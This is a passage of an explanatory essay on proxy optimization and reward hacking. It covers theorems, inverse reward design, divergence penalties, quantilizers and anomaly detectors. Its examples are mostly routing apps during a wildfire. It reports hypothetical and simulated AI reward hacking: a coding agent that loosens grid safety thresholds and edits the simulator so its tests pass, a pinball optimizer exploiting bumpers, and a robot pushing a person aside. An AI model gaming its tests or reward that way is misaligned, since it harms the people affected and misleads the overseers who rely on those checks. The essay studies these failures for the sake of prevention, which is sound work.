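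The theorem also concerns unlimited optimization. If a spike covers one-millionth of the options, a system that compares 1,000 random options has only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

These are good reasons not to worry much about isolated spikes, but they are less reassuring about proxies that are simple and wrong. Travel time is a very simple proxy, yet it can favor an evacuated street. This kind of error can occur without an unlucky training run, and a preference for simple functions wouldn't remove it.

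The most common mistake in designing a proxy is to leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a system whose proxy covers only some of the attributes people care about, when limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. It proves that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve something the proxy measures, and get a better score.

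One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is hard to measure. The table shows one path the system might take, assuming it treats the two attributes in the proxy equally, treats the two left out equally, and can't push any attribute below 0.

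| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A test that stopped partway would show that both the proxy and the true value had improved. Someone who extended that trend would expect more optimization to help, when any more would do harm.

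Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Roughly, the conditions are that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

Neth (2026) replies in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this establishes less than it seems to, because an omitted attribute may not be able to fall that far. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy measures only happiness. Full optimization produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 units of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Neth also points out that the conditions exclude any scale of value with a lower bound, though optimizing a proxy can do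 harm on those scales too.

Neth's first criticism matters in practice. Before worrying about an omitted attribute, a designer should ask how far it could fall from its current level. An optimizer can do little to reduce the diversity of a feed that already shows everyone the same few videos, but it could make a road network much less safe if nearly everyone on it currently avoids evacuation zones.

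Even a proxy that includes every attribute can fail. Cross and colleagues consider one that rewards every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates. A restaurant's AI agent might be rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a proxy does guarantee that the system will end up somewhere that no attribute could improve without another getting worse, and the very worst outcome is possible only if the available options form an unusual shape.

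A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding progress toward a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can either pursue its final goal or stay at an intermediate one, valuable only as a means. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, staying there can earn more on average. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. Staying at an intermediate goal worth 5 points per step then earns 50 times as much. Designers have a reason to add such rewards, because an agent that rarely gets a reward has little to learn from.

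### How much a proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a capable enough optimizer ends in catastrophe with any proxy that contains too little information about what people want. This is a stronger result than showing that bad proxies exist. The paper defines catastrophe as average performance below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what a system that knew nothing could achieve. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless, whereas a highly capable robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective.

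In their model, acceptable outcomes are rare, and most particular outcomes are out of reach in any given environment. The designers therefore have to identify many acceptable outcomes, so that at least one is attainable. The minimum information the proxy needs is

bits ≥ D / a

where *a* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried (taking the outcome for which this is highest), and *D* measures how far the safety threshold is above the performance expected from optimizing an unrelated objective.

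The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective achieves about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. With *a* at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a large company could probably supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitively large total by assuming that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designers would need millions or billions of outcomes.

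Marklund and colleagues also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In reality, someone who learns that one evacuated street is dangerous has learned something about the next. They argue that grouping similar outcomes wouldn't necessarily reduce the requirement, but they still treat the groups as independent. So the theorem answers the objection about likelihood only to the extent that human values really are this hard to generalize. Marklund and colleagues also prove that with limited optimization, even a proxy with little information can improve on the starting point.

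Their hypothetical example of a coding agent raises a separate problem, which is that passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the system being tested can edit the test. The agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy measures the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces them by loosening the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

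### Guarantees that cover every policy

A designer might want the stronger assurance that raising the proxy can never lower the true value, however the system behaves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Suppose instead that the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or not, with nothing in between, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a set of clean rooms above one that is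 worth more to the owner.

That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose its policy is to clean the attic half the time and otherwise clean nothing. The proxy gives this policy 0.5 points and gives always cleaning the kitchen 0, but the owner would rather have the kitchen clean. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all policies as equal. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help.

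If the system instead has a finite list of policies to choose from, and they don't all lead to the same behavior, then an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective always exists. But to find one, the designer would need to know how the true objective ranks the policies.

Failing this standard isn't strong evidence of danger. Skalse and colleagues describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and say that their definition may be too strict. It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which optimization is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy scores that outcome low. They also cite experiments by Pan and others that tested proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Pan and others built those proxies by hand to study the problem, so the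 result doesn't estimate how often commercial systems fail, but it does show that reward hacking can happen without a contrived spike.

A more practical check is to measure things that the system was never optimized for. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes testing on held-out proxies as well as held-out examples. Testing a routing app on new trips shows whether it still finds fast routes, but not whether speed is a good enough proxy for what drivers want. To test that, the designer could count how often drivers brake hard, turn back at a roadblock or abandon the route, as long as none of these measures were used in training. The paper also warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, so a stronger model needs its own 30,000 trials even if the proxy hasn't changed.

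## Designing the objective and limiting how hard it is pursued

A designer who finds that optimizing a proxy steers users toward a hazard can either change the proxy or limit how hard the system optimizes it. Changing the proxy is usually better if the designer can describe the hazard beforehand, as with an evacuation zone. Limiting the optimization can also reduce the danger from hazards nobody anticipated, but it makes the system less useful on ordinary days.

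### Adding a cost or a ban

The simplest change is to include the hazard in the score. A routing app could rank routes by

score = travel time + (probability of the hazard × cost of meeting it)

and recommend the route with the lowest total. Suppose the designer decides that entering an evacuated street is as bad as a 10-hour delay. In the invented detour example, an empty-looking detour has a 0.45% chance of being under evacuation, averaged over the year. This adds 2.7 minutes to its score, so a detour that saves eight minutes still wins. On the fire day the probability is about 70%, which adds seven hours, and no detour is worth that.

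The penalty therefore helps only if the app has data showing that it is a fire day. If the app used the year's average, it would add 2.7 minutes on the morning of the fire and keep sending drivers into the evacuation zone. To outweigh an eight-minute saving with the average alone, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 30 hours, and the app would then avoid quiet streets all year.

With a ban, the designer doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize a dangerous state. Waze's advance evacuation zones work roughly like a ban when an authority has supplied the boundaries. A ban can also cover more than the hazard. Dropping some smaller streets from Waze, as Paul Krekorian requested, would have kept some detours off them during the fire without anyone predicting it, but would have slowed trips on other days. But as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints only move the difficulty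 from writing a good objective to writing good constraints. For example, a ban on evacuated streets doesn't keep detours off the inhabited street next to the zone, which residents may need in order to leave.

### Google's ten-city experiment

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google changed the routing objective in Google Maps in 10 major American cities. The full results appeared in Nature Cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments with a history of congestion and raised the penalty that the algorithm assigned to them, which diverted some trips. The alternative routes had to have similar travel times and use similar types of road.

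For six months, each city alternated daily between the altered algorithm and the usual one. This is a better design than assigning each driver to one version, which would have hidden part of the effect because drivers who stay on a congested road also benefit when others leave it.

The altered algorithm changed fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, or 0.5% at the busiest times.

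So a company can make its app account for something other than each driver's own travel time, and most users will get the same route as before. Adding a penalty for evacuated streets would require the same kind of change. Choosing the streets would be harder, because Google picked its segments from historical data, whereas an app would have to identify an evacuated street within minutes.

The published summary doesn't report whether the new routes exposed drivers to more or fewer hazards. In Atlanta, the change moved traffic from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, and those roads may have a different crash rate. The rule about similar road types probably prevented worse outcomes, such as highway traffic on residential streets. Google could measure the change in hazards by comparing crashes and closures on the new routes with those on the routes the usual algorithm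 would have recommended.

### Removing the incentive to change users

Some harms are hard to write a penalty for. A designer who wanted to penalize a feed for changing its users' political opinions, for example, would first have to decide which opinions users ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing the incentive to change such things. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. The designer specifies the delicate part, and training scores each action as if that part had developed the way it would have under some default behavior.

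The simplest example is a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designer labels the person's position as delicate, training scores the short path as if the person were still there. The robot then gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long path.

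The same method removes the incentive in the feed that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. In the rough calculation earlier, showing a left-wing user eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones got 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing posts alone. Calculated with the user's original tastes, the 22 left-wing posts get only 8.8 clicks and the whole strategy gets 9.6, so showing only the left-wing posts the user already likes becomes the better choice.

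A delivery platform could do something similar by treating riders' speed as delicate. If it calculated time limits as though everyone rode legally, hurrying would no longer shorten the next limit.

Removing the incentive doesn't always remove the harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended influence, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They think people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, but they don't know of a way to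 prove it.

The method also depends on knowing what would have happened under the default behavior. Experiments can establish this without further assumptions only for effects that take a single step. For longer effects, the designer has to simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how people's tastes normally change, or treat their tastes as fixed from the start.

Shortening the period over which the system earns rewards can also weaken the incentive. In the feed example, polarizing the user increased total reward over 30 posts but not over 14. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic" training, which ignores outcomes beyond a time limit, so it doesn't reward elaborate long-term plans. Myopic training wouldn't have prevented the wildfire detours, because exploiting streets that were already empty didn't require a long-term plan.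 Path-specific objectives wouldn't have prevented them either, because the app hadn't emptied the streets.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Costs, bans and path-specific objectives all require someone to name in advance the hazard or the thing that needs protecting. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to reduce this burden in *Inverse Reward Design* by having the system treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. A designer writes an objective with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence for others.

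In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava, which the robot encounters after she deploys it. If it follows its objective literally, it might drive straight through, because the objective has no penalty for lava.

Inverse reward design asks which true objectives could have led Alice to write the objective she did. It assumes that

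probability of the stated objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior it produces on the training maps)

where β is larger for a more competent designer. The training maps contain no lava, so an objective that hates lava and one that loves it produce the same behavior there. Alice's choice is evidence that she dislikes grass, but it says nothing about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about lava remains as large as it was at the start.

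The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the short route through the lava is worth 8 points plus the value of the lava, and the long route around it is worth 5. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20, the short route is worth 8 on average, and a robot that maximizes the average will still take it. A robot that compares worst cases will go around, because the short route could be worth as little as −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of possible objectives.

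The experiments used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot could directly detect the type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped with a harder version in which lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The objective relied on only one of the sensors, but both had been equally accurate in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one Alice would have trusted. It went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

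The harder tests gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. The method still worked well if Alice had fitted her objective to the raw measurements. It worked less well if a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The objective then depended on the measurements in a more complicated way, so it was harder to infer what Alice might have wanted. The labels also misled a robot that took the objective literally, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. A routing app may have a related problem if it reduces each street to an estimated speed before scoring it, because it then discards information that might have distinguished an evacuated street from a quiet one, such as a sudden drop in the number of phones.

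Unrecorded harm is also a problem. If Alice's training maps had contained lava that did no visible damage, the robot would have inferred that she didn't mind lava.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that worst-case planning can consider the worst case for each state separately or for a whole trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-state version more robust. It avoids a dangerous terrain if any sampled objective penalizes it, whereas the whole-trip version needs a single sampled objective that penalizes every dangerous terrain.

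The planner also needs a reference point, since an objective has no natural zero. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will stay where it is. For a commuter, the reference might be the usual route, and the app would recommend a detour only if it were better under every objective the designer might plausibly have had. On the morning of the Skirball Fire, such an app could have advised people to stay in traffic.

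Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot like this avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. For example, it would drive around a giant pot of gold. They expect it will need to ask its designer questions. The robot must also already consider the true objective possible, and their experiments used only simple objectives that are weighted sums of features. The method improves on naming every hazard, but it still needs measurements that distinguish the hazard from everything in the training data.

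### Penalizing departures from the baseline

A system can stay close to behavior that is already acceptable instead of guessing what the designer wanted. The on-ramp cars described earlier did so much damage because they did something human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting from the proxy score a penalty that grows as a policy departs from a baseline of acceptable behavior.

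The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², measures how much a new policy's behavior differs from a baseline policy's. For each state and action, it uses the ratio of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the baseline does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it becomes very large if the new policy often does something that the baseline rarely does.

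Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a proxy with correlation *r* to the true objective under the baseline,

gain in true objective ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains measured in standard deviations of the baseline's scores. If this is above zero, the new policy is better than the baseline. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The guarantee requires that the new policy never does anything the baseline never does.

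The formula can be checked on the example from the discussion of correlations, in which 1 option in 10,000 has a true value of −10 but a proxy score of +5, and the correlation is about 0.99. The table compares the guarantee with what happens when a system picks the option with the highest proxy score.

| Options compared | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | at least +1.5 | +2.4 |
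| 1,000 | 499 | at least +0.1 | +2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4,999 | at least −6.0 | −4.9 |

With 10,000 options, the guarantee is useless and the actual result is terrible. A designer who accepted only policies with a positive guarantee would have stopped before reaching that point.

The designer has to know the correlation to set the penalty. Someone who checked 1,000 random options would probably find no bad ones, estimate the correlation as 1, and set the penalty to zero. A cautious designer should assume a lower correlation than the sample suggests.

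### How well the penalty works in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their penalty with the one companies commonly use when training chatbots on human feedback. The common penalty uses *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. It also compares the actions the two policies would take in each state, but not how often each policy reaches that state.

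The table shows the true objective in three of their five environments. Higher is better, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Simulation | Baseline | Proxy alone | With KL penalty on actions | With χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
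| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits prevented the disasters in all three simulations. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the baseline in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns.

In the glucose simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the baseline at every step, so that each decision looks almost normal, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the policies' actions can miss this problem, but comparing how often the patient reaches each glucose level reveals it. For a chatbot writing a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

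These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one that did best on the true objective. A designer who needs a proxy can't choose the strength this way, because they can't measure the true objective.

### Planning for the worst true objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published a worst-case version of this method in April 2026. They consider every true objective that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their guarantee is

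gain in true objective ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

with the gains again in standard deviations. The main change is the subtraction under the last square root. Any policy that raises the proxy has to depart from the baseline to some extent, and the formula doesn't penalize that unavoidable part. For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.46, while the earlier formula guarantees only 0.38.

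In experiments, the new method did better than the earlier one under the worst-case objective and about as well under the true objective. When the objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, a variant of the method also shows which weights would hurt the policy most. A designer could use this to find what the proxy is missing. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true objective depended on features that weren't in the proxy, as is likely with a hazard that nobody has identified.

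Like the earlier method, this one needs an assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

States that the baseline never visits are a bigger problem, because the correlation doesn't cover them and the worst case there is therefore unlimited. Both methods estimate visit frequencies with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's behavior from the baseline's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, and that its policies still visited states the baseline never did. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. They excluded runs that reached such states from the average and reported separately how often those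 runs occurred.

In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator found no such states. Liu and colleagues say this may be because it can't recognize rare events, and they leave the problem for future work. This is the most important limitation for someone worried about evacuated streets, because the danger is in the states that these averages exclude or the discriminator misses.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

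Switching from KL divergence to χ² matters most when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the baseline, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the high scores come from errors, these policies may be no better than the baseline on the true objective.

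A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the baseline in KL divergence if it very occasionally produces a reply that is vastly overrated. Suppose the baseline's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/x³ chance that a reply scores above *x*. A policy could make 1 reply in 100 score above 1,000, which raises the average score by at least 10. The baseline would produce such a reply only once in a billion tries, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15. If the policy instead makes 1 reply in 100,000 score above a million, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003.

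This trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above *x* fell as e⁻ˣ, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10. A χ² penalty would strongly penalize the trick even with the heavy tail, since χ² is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second.

A near-zero KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a system avoids rare hazards. The second policy's exposure ratio for the overrated replies is 10 trillion.

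Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Putting the best sequence they found into 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only 0.03 and required a KL divergence of about 13. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so a much more overrated one may exist.

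Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization with a KL penalty improves the true objective when the errors are both light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. In practice the errors probably are related to it, as they are for an evacuated street. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

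Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but a cap can cause trouble when the real stakes are extreme. Once a loss reached the cap, a stock-trading system would receive no further penalty for a larger one. Routing apps have a natural cap, because a detour can't save more time than the trip would have taken. A modest error in a bad direction was still enough to cause the wildfire detours.

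### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits optimization without any estimate of correlation or tails. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes it. The designer chooses a fraction *q* and a baseline that produces acceptable options. The system ranks the baseline's options by proxy score and picks at random from the top *q*, in proportion to how often the baseline would choose each one. With *q* = 1 it copies the baseline, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

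The limit on exposure takes two steps to derive. If the baseline chooses an option with probability *b*, the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0 if the option is outside the top *q*, and with probability b/q if it is inside, because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again. (An option on the boundary gets something in between.) No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Adding up all the hazardous options gives

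exposure ≤ baseline exposure / q

so the exposure ratio is at most 1/q. This is true for any proxy and any hazard, including one that nobody has thought of.

In the example with 50 detours, each detour has a 5% chance of being under evacuation, and evacuated roads always look fastest. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks at random from the 10 fastest-looking detours. Its chance of picking an evacuated road is at most 5% / 0.2 = 25%, compared with 92% for an app that always picks the fastest-looking detour and 5% for one that picks at random from all 50.

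The table shows how much of the time savings this gives up, assuming the savings of the 50 detours follow a bell curve. The last column gives the improvement over a random detour as a share of the fastest detour's improvement.

| Choice among 50 detours (invented) | Exposure | Share of time savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 0% |
| Random from the top half | 10% | 35% |
| Random from the top fifth | 25% | 61% |
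| Random from the top tenth | 49% | 76% |
| The fastest-looking | 92% | 100% |

On the fire day, giving up 39% of the time savings to cut exposure from 92% to 25% is clearly worthwhile, but on the other days of the year, drivers would lose the same 39% and gain almost nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this objection to limited optimization in general. It argues that weaker optimization restricts a system's abilities uniformly and sacrifices too much performance for the safety it adds.

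Comparing fewer routes would also lower the risk, but a quantilizer saves more time under the same limit on exposure. Picking the fastest of five random detours caps the exposure ratio at 5, as does picking at random from the fastest fifth of 50. The first method saves about 1.2 standard deviations more time than a random detour, and the second saves about 1.4. Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer under the same limit.

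Quantilizers also handle rare hazards better than a cap on χ² does. Capping χ² at some value guarantees only that

exposure ≤ p + √(χ² × p × (1 − p))

where *p* is the baseline exposure. Picking at random from the top half gives a χ² of 1. For a hazard that the baseline meets once in 10,000 trips, the quantilizer's exposure is at most 2 in 10,000. Another policy with the same χ² could have an exposure of 1%, about a hundred times the baseline's.

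### How quantilizers perform

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of human players as the baseline. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. An ordinary optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

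Quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three games. But only one, the q = 0.01 quantilizer in the hopping robot game, did substantially better than imitating the human players. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A designer who has good recordings of safe behavior should therefore check whether a quantilizer improves on copying them.

The experiments also differ from the theory because Carey had only a sample of the baseline's behavior and trained networks to imitate the best part of it. These networks could make mistakes that neither the human players nor an exact quantilizer would make, so the 1/q limit no longer strictly applied.

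Carey also shows that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the proxy leaves out only harms, so that it never underestimates an option. The quantilizer then loses at most 1/q times the hidden harm the baseline causes. If the proxy may underestimate good options, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. Detours fit the first case reasonably well, since travel time leaves out danger. If entering an evacuated street is as bad as losing an hour, the baseline's hidden harm on the fire day averages three minutes per trip, and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 could raise this to 15 minutes. That is more than a typical detour saves, so drivers might still be better off without the recommendation.

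### Repeated choices and unsafe baselines

The 1/q limit applies to one choice at a time. If each driver's danger is separate, the total over many drivers is still at most 1/q times the baseline's total. But some harms depend on a combination of choices. Suppose a narrow canyon road becomes blocked only if three drivers in a row take it. With q = 0.2, each driver can be up to five times as likely to take it as under the baseline, so the blockage can be up to 125 times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing all three choices together would restore the limit of 5, but an app can't easily do this for drivers who ask at different times.

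A quantilizer's safety also depends on the baseline it samples from. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trustworthy baseline would come from.

Cross and colleagues see their results on proxies as a reason to use designs such as quantilizers. How safe a quantilizer is depends on its baseline, the distribution of options it samples from. To illustrate this, we can extend their two-switch railway example to an invented junction with 10 switches. Suppose only one of the 1,024 settings causes a crash, and that setting scores highest on the proxy. A strong optimizer then always crashes the trains. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of all settings crashes them about 1% of the time, which is still intolerable for a railway, because choosing settings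 at random isn't a sensible baseline. If human signal operators would choose the crash once in 100 million decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of their decisions would choose it at most once in 10 million.

Many real baselines already include the hazard. For OpenAI's April 2025 update, the obvious baseline was the March version of GPT-4o, which was already sycophantic. A delivery platform's records include riders who went against traffic on almost every order, so a quantilizer based on those records would recommend doing the same. Drivers' own routes are a reasonable baseline on most days, but an evacuation can make them a bad one within an hour. If the evacuation zone covers 20% of the detours drivers would choose, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 could send every driver into it.

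## Detecting conditions the system has not learned from

Drivers' usual routes can become unsafe within an hour, so a system that stays close to them also needs to detect when conditions have changed. *Anomaly detection* flags inputs or behavior that differ from what the system has learned from. It mainly protects against states the system has not seen, not against harm that its data fails to record.

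A routing company can watch its input, such as the number of phones on each street. A street that is far emptier than usual for a Wednesday at 8 a.m. may be under evacuation, though it may also be a school holiday. The company can also check feeds of closures, fires and floods, which show why a street is empty if somebody has reported the cause. Finally, it can watch for a sudden concentration of its own recommendations on one small road, which suggests that something unusual has happened, even if nobody knows what.

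An alarm based on the app's behavior goes off only after the app has sent the drivers, and a company that monitors many roads will get many false alarms. Suppose an app recommends a certain lane 20 times an hour on average, independently for each driver, and the alarm goes off at 40. Chance alone would trigger it about once in 19,000 hours, or a little over two years. A company monitoring 10,000 such lanes would get a false alarm about every two hours. Real traffic comes in bursts, so false alarms would probably be even more frequent.

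### How a detector sets its threshold

A basic detector scores how unfamiliar each situation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a street normally has 40 phones on it between 8 and 9 on a Wednesday, with a standard deviation of 8. The detector can use

unfamiliarity = (usual number − current number) / standard deviation

so an hour with 12 phones scores 3.5. The designer usually has no examples of the hazard, so the threshold has to come from ordinary data. If the counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 flags the emptiest 1% of ordinary hours, which are those with 21 phones or fewer.

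This works badly on quiet streets. A lane that averages 2 phones an hour has none in about 13.5% of ordinary hours, so an alarm triggered by an empty hour would give far too many false alarms. Keeping false alarms at 1% would require waiting for 2.3 hours without a phone, and by then the morning commute would be over.

Other detectors combine several measurements. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes one that looks for tampering with an AI system's rewards. It computes ten features of the reward record, including the average, the trend and the number of sudden jumps, and flags any run that scores above the 90th percentile of its training data. If those data come from ordinary runs, it will flag about a tenth of ordinary runs.

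Researchers often summarize a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random hazard gets a higher score than a random ordinary case. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50%. But a detector in use works at a single threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, and its false alarm rate depends on that threshold. Suppose the scores of hazards and of ordinary cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 90%. If the designer allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary cases, the detector will catch only 30% of hazards. Catching 95% of hazards would mean false alarms on 43% of ordinary cases. To catch 95% with only 1% false alarms, the detector would need an AUROC of about 99.75%.

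*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a set of 3.1 million images for testing detectors, found that detectors with an AUROC above 90% could still raise many false alarms at high detection rates.

### Confidence, distance and their test results

Most detectors for neural networks use one of two signals. Confidence methods treat a low probability for the classifier's top label as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Distance methods compare the network's internal features for the new input with those for the training data. They often use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the features are from the center of the nearest class, adjusted for how much they normally vary.

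Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither signal measures unfamiliarity itself. A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary but ambiguous photo, and one trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Travel-time models probably have the same weakness, since they can predict speed without distinguishing between the reasons a street is empty.

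In larger tests, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they chose those features by looking at the unfamiliar images, which a designer can't do without knowing what the system will encounter. The best features for one set of images also made the detector worse on others.

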